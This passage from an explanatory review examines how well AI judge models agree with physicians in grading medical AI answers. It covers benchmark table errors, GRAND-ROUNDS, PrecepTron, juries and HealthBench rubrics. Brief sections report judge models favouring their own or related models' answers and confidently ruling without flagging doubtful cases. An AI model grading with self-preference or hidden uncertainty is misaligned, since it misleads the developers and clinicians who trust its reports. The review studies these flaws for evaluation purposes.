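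The organ samples also seem to be smaller than stated. The paper lists 80 heart cases, but nearly all the heart scores are even whole numbers, such as 52%, 56% and 72%. A score of 52% would mean 41.6 correct verdicts out of 80, but it works out to exactly 26 out of 50. By the same check, the brain scores fit 56 cases instead of the listed 80, and the eye scores fit 71 instead of 73. Over all 13 organs, the scores fit 760 cases instead of 1,026. Perhaps the team calculated them on an earlier, smaller version of the test. With 50 cases, the interval for an organ grows to about ±14 points.

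Some judges' scores are consistent with even fewer cases. MiniCPM-V2-6, a small open model, has a heart score of 39.47%, which is 15 out of 38. The team may have dropped verdicts that it couldn't read. If so, a judge that fails to give a usable answer on a quarter of the cases isn't penalized, even though a hospital using it would notice the missing answers.

The separate table of scores by clinical department does fit 1,026 cases. In that table, o1 chose correctly in 670 cases (65.3%) and Qwen2-VL-72B in 615 (59.9%). Both scores are well below the headline figures, partly because each headline figure is a plain average of the 13 organ scores, so an organ with 50 cases counts as much as one with 79. The missing cases may explain the rest of the gap. The department figures seem safer to quote. In them, o1 leads by 5.4 points, which is more than the margin of 4.2 and so unlikely to be luck.

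### Errors in the printed tables

Some of the paper's more surprising findings look like clerical errors. GPT-4o's overall score of 52.06% would make it one of the worst judges, but its 13 organ scores average 56.33%. The text lists Gemini and Qwen2-VL-72B as having the best heart score, at 76%. In the tables, both score 72%, while InternVL3-8B and GLM-4v score 76%, a difference of two cases out of 50.

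Qwen2-VL-7B's scores were almost certainly entered one column too far to the left, which would explain why the team found it unexpectedly leading in general surgery with 65.82%. The other judges' general surgery scores fit 109 cases, and no whole number of correct verdicts out of 109 gives 65.82%. But 52 out of 79 does, and the next column, gastroenterology, has 79 cases. The neighbouring scores in the row also fit if each moves one place to the right. With that correction, the model's score in general surgery is 44.04%, the lowest or close to it.

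The medical models' results have more serious problems. The paper concludes that models with medical training judge poorly, averaging 54–55%. In the detailed organ tables, however, the rows for LLaVA-Med and STLLaVA-Med exactly repeat other models' rows. LLaVA-Med's six abdomen scores are identical to MiniCPM-V2-6's, and its six breast scores are identical to Claude 3.5's eye scores. Med-Flamingo's rows contain almost the same numbers as STLLaVA-Med's in a different order. Three of the five medical models therefore have no usable organ scores. The other two, MedDr and HuatuoGPT-Vision, score slightly above chance and about the same as general models of their time. DeLucia and colleagues found something similar for OpenBioLLM-70B, whose medical training didn't help it notice omissions, but two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

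The accuracy score of 64.85% for o1 on the abdomen is also puzzling, because no whole number of correct verdicts out of 80 or fewer gives that percentage. Averaging several runs could produce it, but the paper doesn't describe any repeated runs. Publishing the individual verdicts would settle this and most of the other discrepancies.

### Training a judge on a larger model's answers

The team also tried to make a better judge by training Qwen2-VL-7B, which was barely above chance. They trained it in two ways, using 10,000 other difficult questions from the same five datasets.

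In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs. Here a larger relative, Qwen2-VL-72B, wrote the examples, and the team treated them as the correct answers. The other method was direct preference optimization, or DPO, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of its starting state, π_ref. For a prompt x with a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the penalty is

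−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and β sets how strongly the preferences count. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a score that measures how much more likely an output has become since training began. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of the preferred output by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. With β = 0.1, the formula gives σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the penalty falls to 0.37. In the team's pairs, the preferred output always came from Qwen2-VL-72B and the rejected one from Qwen2-VL-2B.

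No clinician labelled any of this training data. The student learns to imitate Qwen2-VL-72B, including its mistakes, and that model disagrees with the physicians on about 35% of the test cases, or 40% by the department figures. DPO also pushes the student away from the right answer in cases where the small model is right and the large one is wrong.

The score rose from 52.16% to 57.46% with supervised fine-tuning and to 54.91% with DPO. The team calls both improvements substantial. The 5.3-point gain from supervised fine-tuning is slightly more than the margin of error, which is 4.3 points on 1,026 cases and 5.0 on 760, and it closes about 40% of the gap between the student and its teacher. The 2.75-point gain from DPO is well within the margin. The supervised version did worse on eye cases, where its correct verdicts fell from 44 out of 71 to 34, though a drop of that size could also be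 chance.

Training designed for judging can produce larger gains. Li, Wei and colleagues report that teaching a 7-billion-parameter model to judge added 14.7 points on VL-RewardBench. On the medical test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no training as a judge scored 7.5 points higher than the better of the two trained judges, so a developer would have gained more by switching to the newer model. The Med-RewardBench team had physicians label only the test cases, so it is still unknown whether clinicians' labels would have worked better for training than the larger model's.

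## How closely do current judges agree with physicians?

Studies from 2026 tested newer judges than Med-RewardBench did, this time on written clinical answers. Most also measured how well physicians agree with one another. The best current judges match physicians on some tasks and fall well short on others, and the tasks differ from judge to judge.

### Agreement on five clinical tasks

The largest comparison is in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, which appeared in September 2026 with a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS. The dataset holds 9,217 physician scores, most of them from seven earlier studies. In those studies, 160 clinicians and nine AI models wrote answers to clinical cases, and 11 physicians scored them, so the standard comes from a small panel.

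The team tested judges on five tasks:

- NEJM CPCs are difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored each list of possible diagnoses from 0 to 5 on the Bond scale, where 5 means that the correct diagnosis is on the list.
- BIDMC ER applies the same scale to real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.
- The Landmark Diagnostic Cases use a 19-point rubric, with credit for candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.
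- The Grey Matters cases ask how to manage a patient, and each question has its own rubric.
- NEJM Healer scores consultation notes out of 10.

The judges received the published rubric but no examples. A judge "agreed" if its score differed from the physicians' score by at most 1 point on the Bond scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Physicians with one another |
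|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM CPCs | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases | 28% | 68% | 30% | 67% |
| Grey Matters | 84% | 80% | 71% | 95% |
| NEJM Healer | 82% | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| BIDMC ER | 91% | 86% | 87% | 88% |

The best judge matched the physicians' figure on three of the five tasks. Claude was the best judge on two of those tasks and Gemini on the third. A developer who chose Claude for its results on emergency cases would have picked the worst of the three judges for the CPCs and the Landmark cases.

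Some of these percentages are less impressive than they look because the physicians scored the CPC answers highly, at about 4.4 out of 5 on average. A judge that gave every answer a 4 without reading it would have agreed with them about three-quarters of the time or more, which is as good as Claude's 74%. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, ties with GPT-5 on the CPCs at 87% but agrees with the physicians on only 17% of the Grey Matters cases.

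On the Landmark cases, Gemini lands within 10% of the physicians' score as often as another physician does, but its weighted kappa is 0.80, compared with 0.92 for the physicians. Weighted kappa penalizes large gaps most, so when Gemini falls outside that 10% range, it probably misses by more than a physician does.

### The same judge can be harsh and lenient

On the CPCs, Claude's scores averaged 71% of the maximum and the physicians' averaged 88%. On the emergency cases, Claude's averaged 82% and the physicians' 78%. Both tasks use the Bond scale, so its wording can't explain why the gap reversed. A fixed correction wouldn't help either, because adding the 17 points needed to match the physicians' average on the CPCs would raise Claude's emergency average to 99%.

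GPT-5 came closest to the physicians' average on the CPCs, at 80%. On the Landmark cases, it averaged 59% and Claude 57%, while the physicians and Gemini both averaged 74%. This gap largely explains why GPT-5 and Claude agreed with physicians on less than a third of the answers, since a judge that usually scores 15 points too low will rarely be within 10 points of the physicians' score.

A gap this large could change a study's conclusion. Suppose physician graders gave a group of doctors an average score of 74% on the Landmark cases, and a developer then uses GPT-5 to grade a new model that is exactly as good as those doctors. The model would score about 59% and look much worse than the doctors. If Gemini graded it instead, the two would look equal.

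### Training a judge on physicians' scores

Med-RewardBench trained its judges on a larger model's output, whereas GRAND-ROUNDS trained a judge called PrecepTron on a surprisingly small number of physicians' scores. PrecepTron is based on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patients' data elsewhere.

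The team adapted the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W + (α/r) × B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Only A and B change during training. The team set r to 16 and α to 32. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000, training then adjusts 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The team suggests that this limit, together with a short training run, keeps the model from overfitting to its few examples.

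Each rubric got its own adapter, except that the two Bond-scale tasks shared one. For each task, the team trained on a fifth of the cases, or on two if the task had fewer than ten, so the training sets ranged from 2 to 46 cases. One case can supply many examples because many people answered it. The two Landmark training cases had 93 scored answers between them.

Most answers in the dataset had high scores, so a model could do well in training by nearly always predicting one. To prevent this, the team sorted the examples into the bottom, middle and top thirds of the scale and repeated those in the smaller groups until each group matched the largest or reached five times its original size. If a task had 60 high, 20 middling and 5 low scores, the model would train on 60, 60 and 25. Without this balancing, agreement on NEJM Healer hardly changed (77% instead of 79%), but kappa fell from 0.72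 to 0.51 because the judge predicted the most common scores more often.

PrecepTron agreed with physicians more often than Qwen3-32B on all five tasks. The gains ranged from 4 points on the emergency cases to 15 on the Landmark cases, where agreement rose from 46% to 61%. PrecepTron matched or exceeded the physicians' own agreement rate on the CPCs (92%), NEJM Healer and the emergency cases, but stayed 15 points below it on Grey Matters. The emergency result is doubtful because kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 while agreement rose. The Landmark and Grey Matters tests cover only four and three unseen cases, so they are better evidence of how the judge performs on new answers than on new patients.

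Prompting worked less well. The team put five scored examples in Qwen3-32B's prompt, which helped on some tasks but cut agreement on NEJM Healer from 76% to 67%. The team also tried GEPA, a program that writes alternative prompts, tests them and keeps the best, but this cut agreement on Grey Matters from 72% to 63%. A stronger model might make better use of the five examples.

Finally, the team had PrecepTron regrade the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. The main findings held in all five. For example, GPT-4 still did well on the CPCs, and diagnoses in the emergency study still became more accurate between triage and admission. This makes PrecepTron useful for comparing new models with those older results. But as the team acknowledges, the regrading doesn't independently confirm the results, because PrecepTron learned its standard from the same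 physicians. If they graded too leniently, PrecepTron does too. Matching group averages also doesn't show that it grades each answer correctly.

### High scores from the first few words

With an automated judge, the team could run an experiment that would have taken physicians far too long to grade. They showed GPT-5 the first 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each case, then added more in steps, and PrecepTron graded the answer at every step. The 50 CPCs in this experiment were published after GPT-5's training data ended, so GPT-5 could not have memorized them.

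A typical CPC is about 1,080 words long. Given roughly the first 40 words or fewer, GPT-5 listed ten diagnoses that included the correct one in 42% of cases. A list of three included it in 14%. GPT-5 reached at least 80% of the maximum score within 50 tokens on all four Landmark cases. It did the same on four of the five Grey Matters questions, three of them within 10 tokens.

Some of this is skilful guessing. After reading "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", GPT-5 correctly listed a rare autoimmune brain inflammation as its first diagnosis. That is a good guess for a case published in a medical journal, but it would be a poor basis for treating a 19-year-old patient.

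The rubrics also explain some of it. In one Landmark case, a 61-year-old woman has a fever and a painful eye. From 50 tokens, GPT-5's three leading diagnoses were two arthritis-related illnesses or infections and an inflammation of the arteries. She had infective endocarditis, a dangerous infection of the heart's lining or valves. The answer still earned at least 80% of the points because the rubric rewards well-organised reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The Grey Matters questions often contain the key details. One asks whether to drain fluid from a patient's abdomen and chest, and a solver told only that she has cirrhosis can give a good textbook answer.

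PrecepTron also gave at least one questionable score. A 70-year-old woman with a racing heart had an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier procedure. GPT-5 listed three causes of a fast heartbeat but missed this one, and PrecepTron still gave it a 5. The team calls this borderline and suspects that the physicians whose scores PrecepTron was trained on were lenient.

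The experiment shows a limit of every agreement figure in the table above. If a rubric gives nearly full marks to an answer written without most of the patient's history, a judge can agree perfectly with physicians who use it and still not check whether the solver considered that history.

### Choosing the best system and ranking the rest

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used direct comparison rather than rubrics. Physicians had put the study's 620 questions to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered them. Then 149 practising physicians compared the answers in pairs, on questions from their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. They rated accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources,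 ease of verification and completeness.

The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs, and Feng and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians'.

| Judge | Average Kendall's tau with physicians |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |
| Jury of several models | −0.067 |

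Four systems form six pairs, so five dimensions give 30 pairs in total. If there were no ties, Gemini's tau of 0.467 means it put 22 of the 30 pairs in the same order as the physicians. Claude matched the physicians on 19 pairs, the jury on 14 and GPT-5.5 on 12. Random ordering would match about 15.

Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed with physicians on the best system but differed on the other ranks. A judge that placed OpenEvidence first on every dimension would order at least 15 pairs correctly. GPT-5.5 and the jury each ordered fewer than 15 correctly, so they did not place OpenEvidence first on every dimension. If Gemini did, it ordered only 7 of the remaining 15 pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing.

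Part of that disagreement is probably noise in the physicians' ranking. On accuracy, Claude's win rate minus its loss rate was −1.5 percentage points and Gemini's was −2.1, and the 0.6-point gap between them is far smaller than the margin of error. A judge that reversed those two would score lower on agreement without being clearly wrong. The physicians also disagreed a good deal over individual pairs, with weighted kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and only 0.09 on ease of verification. With four systems, swapping two adjacent ones changes tau by 0.33, so these averages are rough.

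The judges were also overconfident, reporting wider gaps between the systems than the physicians did. When the physicians compared Gemini and Claude on accuracy, they called about 45% of the pairs equal. The judges' prompt reserved ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers", which may account for some of the difference.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers who wrote the study work for it. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation, and about half of those who did had an account with the tool. These limitations matter more for OpenEvidence's first-place ranking than for the judges' results, because the judges and physicians saw the same answers.

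### Short answers, and knowing when not to judge

Judges come closest to physicians when the question is narrow. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from fill-in-the-blank flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Five models answered 3,800 of these questions. Ten physicians, who could see the answer on the card, marked each response correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. Nine models then judged the responses in the same way.

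All ten physicians rated a core set of 200 questions. Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.694 with their consensus. Philipp and colleagues also measured each physician's agreement with the consensus of the other nine, which averaged 0.709. 200 questions are too few to distinguish the two figures. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616, and the weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327.

When Philipp and colleagues compared the physicians with one another in pairs, their average kappa was only 0.612. The same physicians look much more reliable when compared with a group, because a majority vote removes individual quirks. GRAND-ROUNDS compared judges with reconciled or averaged scores where it had them, but compared physicians with other individual physicians. High agreement may therefore have been easier for its judges to reach, and "physician-level" agreement there may be slightly less demanding than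 it sounds.

Judges and physicians differed most in how often they declined to judge. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of the answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed best with the physicians, gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. The two smallest judges abstained on 4% to 6% of answers, but did not consistently abstain more often on hard questions.

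A broadly trained model may need to abstain less often than a neurologist grading a question about skin disease. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the consensus on about 12% of the core answers without flagging them, so a hospital that wanted to send doubtful cases to a physician would have to find them some other way. The judges ran on their lowest reasoning settings and might abstain differently on higher ones.

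### Do judges favour their own answers?

Philipp and colleagues also tested whether judges favor their own answers. Of the five judges that had also written answers in the test, four accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. Judges also favored a related model in five of six comparisons.

This measure can't fully separate favouritism from general leniency. It covers only how a judge grades its own answers, so a judge that is lenient with every model's answers would also get a positive result. Comparing its leniency on its own answers with its leniency on other models' answers would distinguish the two. Even real self-preference need not involve a judge recognising its own style. A model that treats a drug as safe in pregnancy may say so in an answer and later accept the same claim when it acts as judge.

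Feng and colleagues found strong self-preference in GPT-5.5, particularly on accuracy and clinical usefulness, although physicians ranked its answers last on every dimension. The GRAND-ROUNDS team found no systematic self-preference in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that study, judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, which may limit the effect of their own preferences more than choosing the better of two answers does. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and questions. For now, the safest choice is a judge from a different model family than any of the models that wrote the answers.

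### Do several judges do better than one?

One remedy for an unreliable judge is a jury, which combines the verdicts of several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. In their review of healthcare studies, Li, Li and colleagues found that juries had some of the highest agreement rates, including 96% for a jury of four models. But that jury checked multiple-choice questions against guidelines, an easy task that may explain much of the high agreement.

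Comparisons on the same answers are a fairer test, and they are discouraging.

| Test | Best single judge | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM CPCs, agreement | 87% | 83% |
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases, agreement | 68% | 44% |
| Point-of-care questions, Kendall's tau | 0.467 | −0.067 |
| German flashcards, kappa | 0.694 | 0.695 |

Averaging judges' scores cancels their errors only when the errors go in different directions. In the Landmark result, the GRAND-ROUNDS jury averaged the scores of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. Claude's average was 17 points below the physicians', GPT-5's was 15 points below and Gemini's was level, so the jury's was about 11 points too low. With no lenient judge to offset the two strict ones, the jury matched the physicians' average less closely than Gemini did alone.

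Philipp and colleagues searched for the best combination of models for the German jury on the same 200 questions they used to score it, which favored the jury. Even so, the best five-model jury improved kappa by only 0.001. A developer with some physician-scored answers would do better to use them to find the best single judge, or to train one. A jury can still be useful for flagging cases on which the judges disagree, which are sensible ones to show a physician.

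### Why a review of 134 studies looks more favourable

In their May 2026 review, Li, Li and colleagues describe the alignment between judges and experts as often moderate to strong. Besides the median agreement of 83%, they report a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies and a median correlation of 0.69 across thirteen. That kappa is higher than any judge's in the German study.

Agreement depends partly on the task. Judges in the review did well when they had something definite to check. One agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 factual statements about patients' hospital stays, while agreement on counselling answers was 73%. The April 2026 completeness study by DeLucia and colleagues set a difficult task, because judges had to work out for themselves what was missing. They wrongly called answers incomplete mostly because of gaps that clinicians considered inessential. When they wrongly passed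 an answer, they usually showed no sign of having detected the omission.

DeLucia and colleagues also gave judges a checklist for each question. On questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, the judges used criteria written by physicians and reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. On the other questions, they used a checklist written by a model, and the AUC fell to about 0.50. DeLucia and colleagues set the HealthBench result aside as circular, because another model, GPT-4.1, had produced the HealthBench labels by applying the same physicians' criteria. The comparison is therefore flawed, but it suggests that the judges could apply a physician's checklist much better than they could decide what belonged on it.

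Agreement also depends on the scoring scale. The German judges chose between "correct" and "incorrect", so slight strictness changes the verdict only on borderline answers. On the 19-point Landmark rubric, a judge that scores every answer two points too low is always outside the 10% tolerance.

The choice of statistic can make the same judge look good or bad. In one study in the review, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. In another, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority 51% of the time.

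DeLucia and colleagues' results show that a judge's F1 can rise without the judge getting better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. F1 combines the share of a judge's "incomplete" verdicts that are right with the share of incomplete answers it catches. With examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3-70B's F1 on HealthBench rose from 0.42 to 0.75, but its AUC, which measures how well it separates the two kinds of answer, went from 0.65 to 0.64. The judge had become more likely to call any answer incomplete. On their other set of questions, where 34% of the answers were incomplete, the best judge had an F1 of 0.52, and calling every answer incomplete would have scored 0.51.

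Each of the review's medians also comes from only 10 to 13 of its 134 studies. Researchers who find that a judge agrees poorly with physicians may choose another judge and never publish the first result, which would push the medians up.

Many of the judges in the review are also old. The most common, GPT-4o, appeared in 34 studies. Newer models seem to agree better with physicians, but the gain varies. In the German study, Gemini 3 Flash's kappa was 0.10 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, while GPT-5.4 Nano's was only 0.02 higher than GPT-5 Nano's. The newest judges in any of these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *AI Consilium*, from October 2026, includes the later GPT-5.6 Sol among its solvers, and it calibrated a judge on physicians' ratings of 110 cases before using that judge to grade 3,040 reports.

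## When physicians disagree, what can a judge be measured against?

When two physicians give opposite verdicts on the same answer, a judge has to disagree with one of them. Researchers have used three standards to decide whether the judge is right. The first is the grades of several physicians, taken either as a majority vote or as a pool of all their labels. The second is a rubric written in advance for each case, so the judge only has to check whether the answer meets each criterion. The third is the patient's later record, which shows what the treating team did and how the patient fared.

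These standards can conflict. Suppose the young man with chest pain had only a small pneumothorax, and a model recommended watching him and repeating the X-ray. Two of three physicians might approve, while the third might write a rubric that gives points only for a chest drain. The record might show that the team put in a drain and that he went home well, but that wouldn't prove he needed one.

### HealthBench and its scoring rule

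HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, relies on rubrics. It has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. Fierce Healthcare, in *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, reported that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. Their rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. OpenAI generated some of the conversations with AI and took others from people who were trying to make models fail. The model being tested must write the best reply it can to the user's last message, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

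Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A judge reads the reply and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the reply meets it. The score is

score = (points of all the criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive points available)

In an invented example, a parent writes that a two-year-old has just swallowed a button battery, which can burn through the gullet within hours.

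| Criterion (invented example) | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to go to an emergency department now | +10 | met | not met |
| Says not to make the child vomit | +6 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs, such as drooling | +4 | not met | met |
| Suggests waiting at home for the battery to pass | −8 | not met | met |
| **Score** | | 16/20 = **0.80** | (6 + 4 − 8)/20 = **0.10** |

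The penalty counts in the numerator but not the denominator, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a harmful one can score below 0. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public re-implementation of the test, individual answers keep their negative scores, and only the final average is limited to between 0 and 1.

One mistake by the judge, overlooking the advice to wait at home, would raise answer B's score from 0.10 to 0.50. As with the missed pneumothorax, points for presentation can also outweigh a dangerous mistake. Adding five criteria about explanation and tone, worth 4 points each, would raise B's score to 22/40, or 0.55, if B met them all. About 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, so thorough answers can earn points on many criteria.

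### What goes into a rubric

A rubric can settle some disagreements before anyone grades an answer, but only because it reflects the views of whoever wrote it. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for Hyperscribe, an AI system that drafts notes from patient visits. They read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five drafts, picked the best and worst, and then wrote the criteria. The median time was 18 minutes per case.

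The clinicians rated their rubrics 4 out of 5 for capturing what "correct" should mean. But they found some kinds of clinical reasoning hard to turn into criteria, and one reviewer called the rubrics "very generic and therefore not nuanced to some situations". Another felt that scoring sometimes required finding differences that didn't matter. Reading the drafts first probably made the criteria more practical, but it also tied them to the mistakes in those drafts.

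Physicians' answers score surprisingly low on rubrics that physicians wrote. On HealthBench, physicians scored 0.13 when they wrote answers without AI and 0.48 when they worked from drafts by April 2025 models. The models alone scored 0.49. A practising doctor may know six warning signs but list only the two that matter most. That may be good judgment, but the omission counts against the answer just as it would if the doctor hadn't known the other four.

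OpenAI released a newer test, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It has 525 cases in which a clinician asks a model for help. Becker's, in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, lists its three areas as consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and each case has its own rubric. The score includes a length adjustment, which should reduce the reward for simply writing more.

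*OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, in The Decoder, reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, the product that OpenAI launched alongside the test. Either the physicians' answers had serious gaps or the rubrics contain many points that a competent physician wouldn't think worth making. The totals don't show which. To find out, a panel of physicians who wrote neither the answers nor the rubrics would have to read both.

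HealthBench Professional has already replaced HealthBench in at least one ranking. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran eight current models on HealthBench and dropped it because the scores no longer separated them well. It kept HealthBench Professional, where current models still differ. Among the ten models that lead its overall index, scores on cases about safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 to 62.5.

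### How well does HealthBench's judge agree with physicians?

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to apply its rubrics and tested that judge against physicians' verdicts. The test covers 34 "consensus criteria", which describe important behaviours and apply to many conversations. For the test, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion.

GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 for a single label is

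F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors)

where "correct" counts the cases on which judge and physician both chose that label, and "errors" counts those on which only one of them did. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. This matters because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". A judge that always said "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

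These invented counts show what a score near GPT-4.1's can look like:

| | Physician: met | Physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 66 | 10 | 76 |
| Judge: not met | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The F1 is 132/153, or 0.86, for "met" and 26/47, or 0.55, for "not met", averaging 0.71. This judge is right in 79 cases out of 100, but it passes 10 of the 23 answers that failed the criterion. If the criterion is "tells the parent to go to an emergency department", those 10 errors matter most, because the answers left out that instruction. GPT-4.1's actual errors may be distributed differently.

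Inspect Evals illustrates the comparison between a judge and the physician majority with a case in which three out of four physicians agreed. But 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, and when two graders disagree, there is no majority.

Replacing the judge may also change the scores of the models being tested. Inspect Evals used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as judge on 250 conversations and gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 0.505, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's own results. On the consensus criteria, o1's error rate was 20%, compared with OpenAI's 8%. The smaller sample and different settings may explain part of these differences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

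### Where the disagreement comes from

Physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of HealthBench's cases. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that neither a few strict graders nor some vague criteria explained much of this disagreement.

With "met" coded as 1 and "not met" as 0, differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in the labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

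Some of the remaining 81.8% reflects differences between answers rather than disagreement between physicians, who may all agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement contributes. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half the chance that two graders disagree, so a 22% disagreement rate corresponds to a variance of 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement over the same answer accounts for about 60% of all the variation in the labels.

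Borgohain and Mariathas then found that differences between the criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement, depending on the statistical model, so rewriting the vaguest criteria would probably help little. Disagreement didn't differ significantly between any two medical specialties. A program given numerical representations of each case's full text couldn't predict which cases the physicians would disagree on.

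Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed 28% of the time when context was missing or wording was unclear, and 13.2% of the time when there was no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were about 2.55 times as high in the first group. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that the evidence is mixed and that a good answer should say so. But if a user asks about a painkiller without mentioning age, pregnancy or kidney disease, each grader may imagine a different patient. Test designers can reduce this disagreement by adding the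 missing details or by stating in the rubric that the answer should ask for them. The benefit would be limited, because these categories of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

### Is there a ceiling on judges?

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 mostly reflects disagreement among the physicians rather than a weakness of the model. Their evidence only partly supports this. A judge that matched every unanimous verdict and sided with one of the two physicians whenever they split would be wrong on half of the labels in 22.5% of cases. It would match about 89% of all the labels, and its macro F1 could reach about 0.86, well above 0.709.

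No real judge could be expected to reach 0.86, because physicians sometimes agree by luck. If two of them are undecided and each effectively tosses a coin, they will give the same verdict half the time, and a judge cannot predict which verdict it will be. The true ceiling must therefore be lower, but nobody has shown that it is as low as 0.709. The physicians' agreement with one another is not a ceiling either, because a judge that follows the more common view can agree with physicians more often than they agree among themselves.

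How much the unexplained disagreement lowers the ceiling depends on its cause. Physicians may hold stable views that differ from case to case, for example on how readily to send a patient with a headache to hospital, and a judge could in principle learn those. Or the same physician might give a different verdict on another day, which a judge could not learn. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists re-examining atypical samples repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. None of HealthBench's physicians graded the same case twice, so its data can't separate stable differences from this kind of inconsistency. Asking a few dozen of them to regrade some old cases would be a simple way to start.

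For now, developers should report a judge's results separately for cases where physicians agree and cases where they disagree. A judge that contradicts two physicians who agree has probably made a mistake, whereas one that rules on a case where they disagree may only have agreed with one physician over the other. Averaging the two kinds of case hides how many likely mistakes the judge makes.

### Writing the rubric from the patient's later record

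In May 2026, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, tried to base the standard on what happened to the patient. They started with MIMIC-IV, a large collection of anonymised hospital records, and cut each admission in two at a random point, usually near the middle. The process then has three steps:

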